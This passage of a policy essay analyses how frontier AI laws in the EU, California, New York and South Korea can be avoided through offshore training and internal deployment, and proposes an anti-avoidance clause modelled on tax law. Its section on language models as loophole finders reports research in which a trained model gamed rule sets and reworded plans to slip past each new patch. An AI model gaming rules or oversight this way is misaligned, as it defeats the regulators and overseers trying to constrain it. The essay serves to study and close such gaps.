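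The guidelines also cover a supplier that stays out of Europe but has a customer that operates there. Suppose the subsidiary in B sells access to an unrelated company in B, which builds a chatbot and offers it to Europeans. The Commission treats the model as having reached the EU market along with the chatbot, and the subsidiary as its provider. The subsidiary can avoid this by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The chatbot company then becomes the legally responsible provider, and has to assess the risks of a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect or fix.

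In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to simplify it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the connecting factors in Article 2 and the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The amendment also changed who supervises corporate groups. The AI Office was already the sole supervisor of most systems that a provider built on its own general-purpose model. It is now also the sole supervisor when the model and the system come from different providers in the same undertaking, which in EU law can include a parent and its subsidiaries. The A-B-C company therefore can't get a different supervisor for its chatbot by having the subsidiary supply the model and the parent supply the chatbot. This rule only decides who supervises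 systems that the Act already covers, so it doesn't bring any new activity in B under the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A group can't get under that revenue threshold by putting its model in a small subsidiary, because the parent's revenue counts too, but the duties still fall on whichever company is the developer.

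*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, describes those duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. It must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party. Every quarter, it must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The paper treats this as one of the most explicit attempts anywhere to cover internal use.

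SB 53 doesn't mention where a model is trained or where its customers live. It defines a developer as whoever trained the model or initiated its training, so a San Francisco company should find it hard to escape the law by renting a cluster in Malaysia. If the company uses a foreign subsidiary, it will say that the subsidiary is the developer and trained the model abroad. California's courts presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. The state can answer that engineers in California wrote the training code and sent it to the subsidiary, so the parent initiated the training. The state seems to have the better argument, but its case would be weaker if the engineers also moved abroad.

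New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its wording close to that of California's SB 53. The thresholds and most of the duties are the same, including the quarterly summaries. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with an office in New York's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement every two years. SB 53 has no register, so California has to work out which companies the law covers.

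Unlike California, New York wrote a territorial limit into its law. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Kwon and Casper describe this as a significant limitation, and it is for a company that stays out of New York altogether. For the A-B-C company, the law's coverage looks rather broad. If New York is country A, the engineers develop the model in part there. If New York is country C, the company deploys it there. Because the law says "in part", moving the computation to B doesn't take the model outside the law as long as some of the development or some of the customers remain in New York.

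Federal law could displace both statutes, but that would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state statute. Displacement would matter most to the A-B-C company if Congress put nothing in the statutes' place, because country A would then become a permissive jurisdiction without the company moving anything.

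The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would forbid them to deploy a system without complying. The bill defines deployment as releasing a system outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that the ban therefore wouldn't apply to a system that never leaves the company, however dangerous it was.

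### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a test of local effects. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A company whose system took at least 10^26 operations to train must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk management scheme and send the government the results. The decree that sets the threshold adds other conditions, so a system can meet the threshold without these duties applying.

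A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it is large enough, for example if it has a million daily users there. The EU has a similar rule, but every foreign provider of a systemic-risk model must appoint an authorised representative, whatever its size.

For the A-B-C company, the Korean law works much like the EU's. If Korea is country C, the company's sales affect Korean users and the law applies to the subsidiary in B. If Korea is country A and all the customers are elsewhere, the company has no obvious effect on the Korean market. The law also defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI and provides it, and a company that provides its model to nobody does not easily fit that definition.

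### The A-B-C company under the four laws

The table describes a company that exceeds every threshold, including the revenue test in New York's and California's laws. "Internal use in B" means the group runs its best model there for its own research and doesn't sell it. The entries in that column are the least certain.

| Law | Sales to customers in C | Training in B | Internal use in B | Testing in B |
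|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered if C is in the EU | No permission needed; notice due if the model is going to the EU market | Probably missed, unless people in the EU use the model or its output | Outside the Act before release; evaluation duties apply once the model is on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Covered if the parent is in California and counts as the developer | No permission needed, but training makes the company a covered developer | Quarterly risk summaries, if the parent counts as the developer | The place doesn't matter; the developer reports summaries of its assessments |
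| New York's RAISE Act | Covered if either A or C is New York | Filing due first, if part of the development is in New York | Quarterly risk summaries, if part of the development is in New York | The place doesn't matter; the developer reports summaries of its assessments |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Covered if C is South Korea | No permission needed; the compute counts towards the threshold | Probably missed, unless it affects Korean users or the Korean market | The place doesn't matter; the company reports its results if the law applies |

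The company gains very little under any of these laws by training abroad, because none of them treats training at home more strictly. It also gains little by testing abroad, because the laws make the developer responsible for its evaluations but don't specify where it must perform them. The company could still use a lenient tester abroad, but one in A would serve it just as well. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but doesn't require them to use any.

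The EU's row would look worse if the EU were country A. A European parent could train a model in country B and sell it only to customers outside Europe, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models might never apply, because the model would never reach the EU market. The Act protects people in Europe regardless of where a model comes from, but does much less to protect people elsewhere from European companies.

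### Models that never reach a market

The risk that a market-based law misses internal deployment matters because internal models are often no weaker or safer than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that developers use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give internal systems access to their own code or the ability to launch training runs. The most valuable internal use is probably AI research. A model may do much of the work of building its successor before the successor goes on sale, possibly without any regulator knowing about either model.

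Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers AI systems used only inside the company that developed them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the question open and finds four readings of Article 2 that would cover such systems. The simplest relies on the phrase "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. A developer whose staff in Paris use its unreleased system has arguably put that system into service.

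Article 2 of the EU AI Act mentions putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. One objection is that the Act therefore doesn't cover models used only inside a company. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive because a frontier model doing useful work inside a company is nearly always part of a system, with tools and permissions attached. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

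The same recital exempts a provider's own model from the model duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, therefore limits the exception to models without systemic risk. A developer could reply that the recital also makes the duties begin when a model is placed on the market, so no obligations are "relevant" before then. The Commission's reading seems to protect the public better, but a recital only guides interpretation and a court might disagree.

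Apollo Research argue that the Act's exemption for scientific research is narrow too. They draw an analogy with EU chemicals law and would limit the exemption to work such as small experiments that don't aim at a product. The exemption might cover a model that a developer builds to study how models deceive people, but it would not cover one that writes code for the next commercial release.

All of this helps only if the internal use is in the EU. The definition of "putting into service" requires use "in the Union", so a model that the subsidiary runs in B for researchers in B doesn't meet it, even on Apollo's reading. If the EU is country C and the company holds its best model back from sale, EU law has no sale or local user to attach to, and perhaps no output either.

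Country A is in a better position because the parent's engineers are there and will want to use the best model. If A is in the EU, their use counts as use in the Union, wherever the servers are. If A is California, SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its frontier models without specifying a location. The company can avoid both rules by moving its engineers to B or by keeping them from using its most capable system, which would be expensive.

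A regulator may learn little about a developer even when the law covers it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to how long the company uses the model, how heavily, or how much it relies on the results. A company could go from trying out a model to depending on it without it ever being clear when the duty began.

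Internal models also change faster than the reports about them. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company decides by its own criteria whether any change is big enough to disclose. If it judges each change separately, it can find all of them too small. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, ties reassessment to changes in ability rather than to the calendar, but the developer still decides which changes are material.

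The reports give regulators limited information. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. In the EU, developers that have signed the code must submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, the AI Office mostly sees the company's general safety framework, which describes procedures rather than what the model can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see monitoring data in real time.

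They also describe a circular problem. To demand information from a company, a regulator must show that the law covers it, but that depends on facts only the company has, such as how much compute it used. New York's register partly solves this by identifying the developers, but it doesn't identify the models they run. Nobody outside the company uses an internal model in B, so no customer can alert the regulator either.

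Employees are then the main independent source of information. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. It is doubtful that California's protection covers staff whom the subsidiary employs in B under B's labour law, so a developer could silence its safety team more effectively by moving the team abroad than by moving the model.

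### Outputs used locally

The EU has tried to reach AI systems located abroad by regulating their output. Recital 22 of the EU AI Act gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign one to do work with a high-risk AI system. The European company lawfully sends its data abroad, the system processes it there, and only the result comes back. That result affects people in Europe even though nobody has sold or used the system there.

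The wording leaves some doubt about output that reaches the Union by accident. Article 2 applies where the output "is used" in the Union, whereas the recital refers to output that is *intended* for use there. If the subsidiary in B uses its model to write a report for a client in B, and the client forwards the report to its Paris office, the subsidiary becomes subject to EU law under the article's wording but not under the recital's narrower version. The narrower version is fairer to the subsidiary, which didn't send the report to Europe, but it lets a company that expects its output to reach Europe say that it never intended this.

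It's also unclear what counts as output. The Act's definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. A credit score that a model in B sends to a bank in C clearly qualifies, but if a clerk or a simple program sits between the two, the company could dispute whether the bank is using the model's output. Computer code is a harder case. If the model in B writes part of an accounting program and Europeans buy the program, they are in some sense using the model's output every time they run it. That reading would extend the Act to a huge amount of ordinary software. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. The opposite reading would let a company export almost anything a model makes without being covered by the Act, as long as it first packaged the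 result as a product.

This problem can also arise with internal deployment. Suppose the unreleased model in B designs its successor, writes the training code and generates much of the training data, and the company then sells the successor in C. C can regulate the successor. Nothing in Article 2 rules out C also treating the successor as the earlier model's output and demanding an assessment of the earlier model, though that would be a bold step for a regulator.

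Apollo Research suggests a less bold use of the rule. If a foreign developer runs an internal system abroad and gives its output to staff in the EU, those staff are using the output in the Union. A single European office could be enough to bring the system under the Act, but the company could avoid this by not sending the output there.

Even if the EU won these arguments, it would gain less than it might seem. The output rule covers AI *systems*, but the duties to evaluate a frontier model and reduce its systemic risks apply to those who place *models* on the EU market. A model whose output merely arrives from abroad has probably not been placed there. For now, the output rule mainly adds the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and some transparency duties. The high-risk duties that Recital 22 addresses don't start until December 2027, so until then a bank doesn't need to involve a clerk in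 B to avoid them for its loan scoring.

### Compute thresholds and heavier inference

All four laws use training compute to decide which models get the strictest treatment. Compute is easy to estimate in advance, and it used to be a fairly good indicator of a model's ability. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model it already has, or use unusually large amounts of compute at inference, which requires no extra training.

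In Ansari's example, a model is trained with 10^24 operations, where a more conventional design would need 10^26. In the EU it counts as a general-purpose model, at ten times the lower compute threshold, so its provider must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. But it has used only a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. In California, New York and South Korea it has used a hundredth of the threshold and is outside the frontier rules. A conventional model with the same ability would be close to or above every threshold.

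The EU can correct this. Its legal test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that they do. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on evaluations, the number of users or the tools it can use. But the Commission has to find out what the model can do, which is more likely if the model is on sale than if it is in a research cluster in B. California's threshold is a fixed number in a statute, which only the legislature can change.

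The EU's thresholds don't count inference compute. Kwon and Casper write that under the EU's code of practice, however, increases in inference compute and access to additional tools are reasons to update the report on a systemic-risk model. Heavier inference can therefore make a developer reassess a model that is already above the threshold, but it can't by itself push a model over it.

Dividing the training between companies can also keep a model below the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission counts everything that a provider does to a model, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model. An independent company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose the subsidiary in B trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. If the other company acted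 for the subsidiary, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 counts, which is over the threshold, so the presumption applies. If the other company was independent, the subsidiary's model stays below the threshold, and the other company isn't a provider because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute.

A corporate group that tried this with two of its own companies would have trouble showing that they were independent. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights, and in the A-B-C group the parent ultimately does. Two unrelated companies, however, could do it without planning to avoid the law, simply because one of them specialises in post-training.

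Thresholds are still useful. They spare small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless, and even Ansari would keep them as a first filter. They are weakest when a developer can reach the same ability through either training or inference, because the threshold gives it a reason to choose inference.

### The November 2026 proposals

In November 2026, Amodei outlined federal legislation for American frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would go well beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

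These measures address the activities that current laws handle worst. A power to block training would attach to the training run, before there was anything to sell, and the waiting period would attach to internal use. Evaluators inside the company could see unreleased models, so regulators would no longer depend on quarterly summaries. Outside testing would address the problem of developers assessing their own models, provided they didn't choose lenient testers.

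They would also increase the incentive to move. A developer that goes abroad can avoid some reporting under SB 53, but under a law like this one it could avoid months of delay or carry out a training run that the government had forbidden. Delay was the main reason to move in the worked example of when moving is worthwhile.

The treatment of foreign subsidiaries would therefore matter more than it does under present law. If Congress gave the government power only over training runs on American soil, the A-B-C company's parent could have its subsidiary in B carry out a run that would be forbidden in the United States. If the law made American parents responsible for their subsidiaries' training anywhere, that arrangement would break the law. The waiting period raises the same question, since the subsidiary could start using the new model in B on the day it finished training. Evaluators would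 need access to the subsidiary's logs and staff as well as the head office's, and B's government might refuse to let them in.

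## Tests of purpose and real activity

A law that lists the activities it covers gives companies a reason to look for one it leaves out. Canada's tax authorities had this problem in the 1980s. Advisers found a gap, Parliament closed it, and the longer, more convoluted wording contained new gaps. Corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 was $1.2 billion below the first forecasts, apparently in large part because companies were using old losses in unexpected ways. In 1988 Parliament added a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets authorities disregard an arrangement made mainly to defeat the purpose of the law. The Supreme Court of Canada recounted this history in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) and described the rule as Parliament's way of interrupting the cycle.

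AI safety law has little that resembles it beyond the non-binding mention of circumvention in Recital 22 of the EU AI Act.

### The three steps

A Canadian court applies the rule in three steps. It first asks whether the arrangement produced a tax benefit, which usually means the company paid less tax or paid it later. To decide, the court can compare what the company did with what it might reasonably have done instead.

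The court then asks about purpose. The rule used to apply only if the company acted primarily to get the tax benefit. Under Canada's current *Income Tax Act*, the benefit need only be one of the main purposes. The change covers transactions since 1 January 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Thorsteinssons, *Bill C-59 and Bill C-69 become law and bring massive tax changes*.

A lot of innocent conduct satisfies both steps. Someone who pays into a pension to save tax intentionally gets a tax benefit, but Parliament created the tax break to encourage such payments. So the court finally asks whether the arrangement abused the law. It determines why Parliament enacted the provision (its "object, spirit and purpose") and whether the result frustrates that purpose.

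The company has to disprove the benefit and show that it had another purpose, while the government has to prove clear abuse.

### What a court needs before it finds abuse

In 1996 Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, bought $120 million of trailers from a leasing company, borrowing about $100 million of the price. It leased the trailers to a second company, which leased them back to the original owner. Prepaid rent and a pledged bond removed most of Canada Trustco's financial risk. For 1997 it claimed $31 million of depreciation on the trailers. An officer had recommended the deal in a memo because the deductions could "shelter other taxable lease income".

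The lender won anyway in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005). The government argued that a buyer with almost no money at risk had borne no real cost. The judges replied that the depreciation provisions used "cost" in its ordinary sense of the amount paid, and that Parliament had mentioned risk expressly where it wanted risk to matter. They added that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt. On the same day, the court applied the same three steps to a scheme for trading losses through a partnership and found abuse, as the tax law site TaxPage (2026) notes.

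Canada's Parliament has since given some weight to the argument that failed, by making a serious lack of economic substance an important sign of abuse. One indication of such a lack is that the deal hardly changed the company's risk of loss or chance of profit. Another is that the company expected more from the tax benefit than from the deal itself.

In *Deans Knight*, a struggling company had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits. Canadian companies can deduct old losses from later profits, but generally not after someone acquires control of the company and changes its business. Control here means holding enough votes to elect most of the board. Matco, a venture capital firm, took only 35 per cent of the votes, but its contract barred the company from doing almost anything without Matco's consent. Matco also chose the company's new business, investing in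 corporate debt. The company raised $100 million from the public and used nearly $65 million of its old deductions to offset its profits.

Seven of the eight judges found abuse. They distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. Here Parliament had used a test of voting control to stop unrelated buyers from using a company's losses to shelter a different business. Matco had done what the provision was meant to prevent while staying just outside its wording.

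Justice Côté, dissenting, argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a test based on votes, and that when a carefully drafted rule leaves a highly foreseeable gap, the gap is probably intentional and using it isn't abuse. The majority disagreed about this provision, but acknowledged that in the earlier case *Alta Energy* (2021), the court had considered Parliament's knowledge and acceptance of a strategy when working out what Parliament intended.

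That argument could weaken AI safety law, because people have been predicting offshore training for years. If country A now passes a testing duty that covers only models trained "in A", the A-B-C company can argue that legislators knew about the gap and chose to leave it. A purpose section in the statute would help counter this argument, because a court would not have to infer the legislature's reasons from old speeches and neighbouring provisions.

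### Economic substance in the United States

American courts developed a similar doctrine from *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, by Preng, Webber and Vasquez, sets out the two-part test. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

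The most important recent ruling is *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A 2017 law taxed American shareholders on certain earnings of the foreign companies they controlled, but only if an American shareholder actually owned the foreign company on the last day of its tax year. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, designed a four-step transaction called Project Soy to exploit this gap. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, Liberty Global sold the subsidiary to the group's British parent on 28 December 2018. It could then treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend out of those earnings and deduct all of it, while the earnings escaped tax because the sale came before year-end.

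Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps did nothing meaningful for it except save tax. It argued that the doctrine wasn't "relevant" under section 7701(o) because the scheme complied with the code and used ordinary steps such as setting up companies. In April 2026 the court rejected this argument and held that the doctrine can override the literal terms of the tax code. The company lost its claim to a refund of about $110 million.

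The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a specific regulation in 2019, but a district court found it invalid because the Treasury had issued it without notice and public comment. Liberty Global had been tracking the Treasury's plans while it revised Project Soy, which went through sixteen versions. The scheme failed under the general doctrine even though the regulation was invalid.

The ruling has not settled the law. In August, over the dissent of three judges, the full court refused to rehear the case in an order also titled *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026). Judge Eid wrote that courts and the government have too much discretion if the doctrine applies whenever a taxpayer seeks a benefit that Congress did not intend. Eid preferred the Tax Court's approach in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), which treats the doctrine's relevance as a separate question to be decided before applying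 the two parts. *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Polk, criticizes the April decision for giving no meaningful guidance.

The American test would not catch the A-B-C company. The company would pass the first part because a data centre full of chips changes its economic position, and it would pass the second by showing that electricity is much cheaper in B. The test works well against Project Soy, whose first three steps had no commercial purpose, but badly against a real investment with mixed motives.

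### The principal purpose test in treaties

Companies sometimes route an investment through a country purely to use its tax treaty, which is called treaty shopping. The OECD's project against profit shifting produced a principal purpose test to stop this, and governments have added it to many existing treaties since 2017. Authorities can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The company keeps the benefit if it shows that granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

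This rule is tougher than the Canadian one because the company, rather than the government, has to make the argument about object and purpose. The phrase "one of the principal purposes" could describe many decisions, since any well-advised company thinks about tax before it invests. The exception has to protect the legitimate ones.

The closest AI equivalent would be shopping for certificates. Suppose A agrees to recognise safety certificates from country D because D has good testers, but D then starts certifying models based on paperwork from B. The A-B-C company uses its paperwork from B to get a certificate from D, then asks A to recognise it. A principal purpose test in the agreement between A and D would let A refuse.

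### Real offices and real relocation

European law has put more weight on whether an activity is real. The British group Cadbury Schweppes had subsidiaries in Dublin that paid a low rate of tax, and Britain wanted to tax the parent on their profits. EU law gives companies the freedom to set up in other member states, so the EU's highest court held in the European Court of Justice's *Cadbury Schweppes and Cadbury Schweppes Overseas* (2006) that Britain could impose this tax only for "wholly artificial arrangements" intended to escape tax. If objective evidence showed that a subsidiary was actually established in Ireland and did genuine business there, Britain could not impose it, even if the group had gone there for the low tax rate. ConfectioneryNews' *Cadbury's tax win signals opportunity for multinationals* (2006) quotes the evidence the judges had in mind: "premises, staff and equipment".

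A company can use that list to work out how to pass the test. A brass plate on a door is not enough, but an office with staff and equipment might be. Irish tax experts welcomed the ruling as a boost to the country's strategy of attracting investment with low tax, according to The Irish Times' *EU court makes 'artificial' companies liable to pay tax*.

A substance test can therefore push real activity abroad. In an invented example, a company can save $20 million a year in tax by setting up a shell in a haven, and the shell costs $1 million a year to run. If the law requires the company to have staff and premises there costing $15 million a year, it still gains $5 million by going, but it also moves jobs abroad. It stays at home only if the required substance costs more than $20 million. A requirement too weak to keep the company at home may leave the home country worse off than no requirement,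 because the country loses jobs as well as tax.

Starting in 2019, several zero-tax havens, including Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Jersey, adopted substance laws under pressure from the EU and the OECD. These laws require companies in certain lines of business, such as finance and intellectual property, to have adequate local staff, spending and premises. Pure holding companies face a lighter test, and a company can pay a local service firm to do much of the required work. These allowances, and the lack of a numerical threshold for "adequate", leave plenty of room for token offices.

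The aggregate figures show no sign that these laws reduced profit shifting worldwide. Gidron and colleagues found that the shifted share of foreign profits rose after 2018 for companies headquartered outside the United States. But their figures combine the zero-tax islands with places like Ireland, where multinationals already had real offices, and can't show whether a particular shell company closed, hired fifty people, or rented a desk. Finding out would require payroll and office records for individual companies from before and after 2019.

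Testing for substance is the wrong approach for AI. Tax law treats an empty office in B as suspicious because the profits reported there were not earned there. In AI safety, an empty office is harmless, and the danger comes from a subsidiary with 36,000 chips and a trained model. The A-B-C company would pass every test of premises, staff and equipment from its first day, and a country that demanded more substance would be requiring it to move more of its engineers to B.

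### How often these tests succeed

The Supreme Court of Canada decided six cases under the general anti-avoidance rule between 2005 and 2023. The government won four and lost two, *Canada Trustco* and *Alta Energy*. Six cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. They are also unrepresentative, because companies with hopeless schemes tend to settle and the authorities tend to drop weak challenges, so the cases that reach the highest court are mostly close ones.

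The accounting firm Crowe writes in *Codified Economic Substance* that the US tax authority's use of the economic substance doctrine "appears to be on the rise". Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) quotes a litigator for a taxpayers' group who expects its use to become even more aggressive. These are advisers' impressions of enforcement, and they don't show whether companies have cut back on tax planning.

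The decided cases show that some companies go ahead despite the risk. Section 7701(o) had been law for eight years when Liberty Global planned Project Soy. Deans Knight's share prospectus warned investors that the tax authority might successfully challenge the company's deductions, and the company still raised $100 million.

This may have been rational. Until 2024, as TaxPage explains, a company that lost under the Canadian rule lost only the tax benefit. A scheme that saved $10 million, cost $1 million in fees and had a one in three chance of surviving would have been worth $2.3 million on average, because a company that lost paid only the fees and the tax it would have owed anyway. Canada now adds a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax if the company failed to disclose the scheme as required. Even with the penalty, the average gain would be about $0.7 million.

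### Precise rules or broad standards

A duty to report any training run above 10^26 operations is a precise rule, while a ban on arrangements that defeat the purpose of that duty is a broad standard. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made an influential case around 2000 for adding standards to tax law.

The argument is that every simple rule gives the wrong answer in some odd cases. These cases usually do little harm because they are rare, but in tax they don't stay rare, since advisers look for them and sell them to clients. A legislature that has only rules must write another one for each odd case, which makes the code longer but no safer. A standard that overrides the rules in abusive cases lets the rules stay short. Weisbach also argued that tax planning produces nothing of value for society, so little is lost if uncertainty deters some people from it.

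The main objection to broad standards is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. British judges held in the *Duke of Westminster* case, reported in 1936, that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and Canadian courts still treat this principle as a starting point. A broad standard lets officials decide afterwards that an arrangement was unacceptable even though it complied with every rule. Judge Eid's dissent raises a modern version of this objection.

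The Supreme Court of Canada answered in *Deans Knight* that the rule mostly affects sophisticated companies that plan elaborate transactions with professional advice and can judge the risk. That reasoning applies even more strongly to frontier AI, because the standard would cover a handful of developers with large legal departments.

Weisbach's second argument is harder to apply to AI. Nobody loses anything if companies are deterred from an artificial lease of trailers, but a data centre in B runs useful services, and a laboratory there may be able to carry out a safety experiment that A forbids. Society loses these benefits if a vague standard scares companies away. Criminal penalties would also be hard to justify under such a standard. A sensible compromise is to let companies ask the regulator in advance whether a project would comply. Canada offers a smaller protection, waiving its penalty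 when a company reasonably relied on published guidance or court decisions about a nearly identical transaction.

### Language models as loophole finders

Looking for odd cases used to require expensive lawyers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do it. They collected 32 real sets of rules in which people had found loopholes that authorities or companies later closed. These covered subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets. They removed the later amendments and trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to score well under the old rules. They gave it the rules and the scoring system but never told it to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the consequences of each plan the first one proposed. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a clause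 to close that loophole, and training continued.

On average, the model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. In the airline example, it suggested booking a cheaper flight with a stopover at the traveller's actual destination, skipping the last leg, and carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final stop.

The training contributed less than that figure might suggest. Sampling many answers from the same model without the training found 53.75 per cent of the loopholes, and four other models found between 46 and 52 per cent after the same training. The loopholes were public knowledge, so the models may have read about some of them, but memory probably isn't the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on invented rules with planted loopholes, where the best version trained on the real rules did over 15 points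 better than models trained on the invented rules.

The model's response to patches is more worrying for regulators, because it kept finding new loopholes when the researchers continued five of the examples for 100 rounds. In the drug patent and credit card examples, it kept the same underlying trick and reworded its plans to comply with each new clause. Many of the patches had banned the visible form of a trick but not its mechanism. Making penalties twenty times larger delayed the discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on the total number found.

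The experiment was a simulation, and the model's only obstacle was a growing list of specific clauses. Nobody could reject a plan because it defeated the purpose of the rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on patches alone, but it doesn't show how well a model would do against a general anti-avoidance rule.

Earlier results were mixed. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reported that a model had identified an apparently new American tax strategy. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that even the best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often failed to exploit a loophole. Models have improved greatly since then, so that weakness is unlikely to offer protection now.

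A frontier developer would be unusually well equipped to avoid its own regulation, because it owns the best available tool for finding gaps in the rules and may have a version that the regulator can't use. But the regulator can search first. Liu and colleagues suggest using AI to look for gaps in a rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype meant to help policymakers do this, although its language models struggled to translate legal text into formal rules. Country A could at least require such a search before it passes an AI safety law, and repeat it whenever a much stronger model appears.

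### A clause for AI safety duties

The following draft adapts the Canadian steps to country A's safety duties.

1. The safety duties in this Act exist to find and reduce the risk of serious harm from frontier models that people in A build or direct, wherever the harm would occur.
2. This clause covers any arrangement by which a company in A, or a company it controls, has a frontier model trained, tested, stored or run abroad or by somebody else, if a safety duty then becomes weaker or stops applying.
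3. The duty applies in full, as if the company had done the work itself in A, if avoiding or weakening the duty was one of the main purposes of the arrangement and the arrangement leaves much the same risk in place.
4. The company must prove what its main purposes were. The regulator must prove that the risk remains.
5. Having real premises, staff or equipment abroad is not a defence.
6. The clause does not apply if the company meets an equivalent duty abroad and gives A's regulator the full results.
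7. A company may ask the regulator in advance whether the clause applies. The regulator must answer within 30 days, and the company pays no penalty for relying on the answer.

Suppose A's testing duty covers only models trained in A, and the A-B-C company trains its next model in B. The duty doesn't apply to that model, so the clause covers the arrangement. The company says it went to B for business reasons. In the worked example of when moving pays, escaping A's rules saved the company $120 million. Without that saving, the move would have cost it $70 million, so the business reasons are hard to believe.

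Now suppose that cheap electricity in B saves the company another $80 million. The move would then make a profit of $10 million even if A and B had identical safety rules. That would make the move relocation rather than arbitrage, and a clause that required avoidance to be the sole purpose would not apply. Under the draft, the regulator can still argue that avoidance was one of the company's main purposes, because it gained $120 million from weaker rules and a net $10 million from electricity. Internal documents would matter a great deal. Canada Trustco's memo and Liberty Global's planning papers both described the tax advantage openly.

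The regulator must also show that the risk remains. This should be easy for training, because the model has the same abilities wherever the chips are, and the same engineers in A wrote its code. The data centre makes no difference under the fifth paragraph. The parent must then test the model as if it had trained the model in A, where the regulator can enforce this duty against it.

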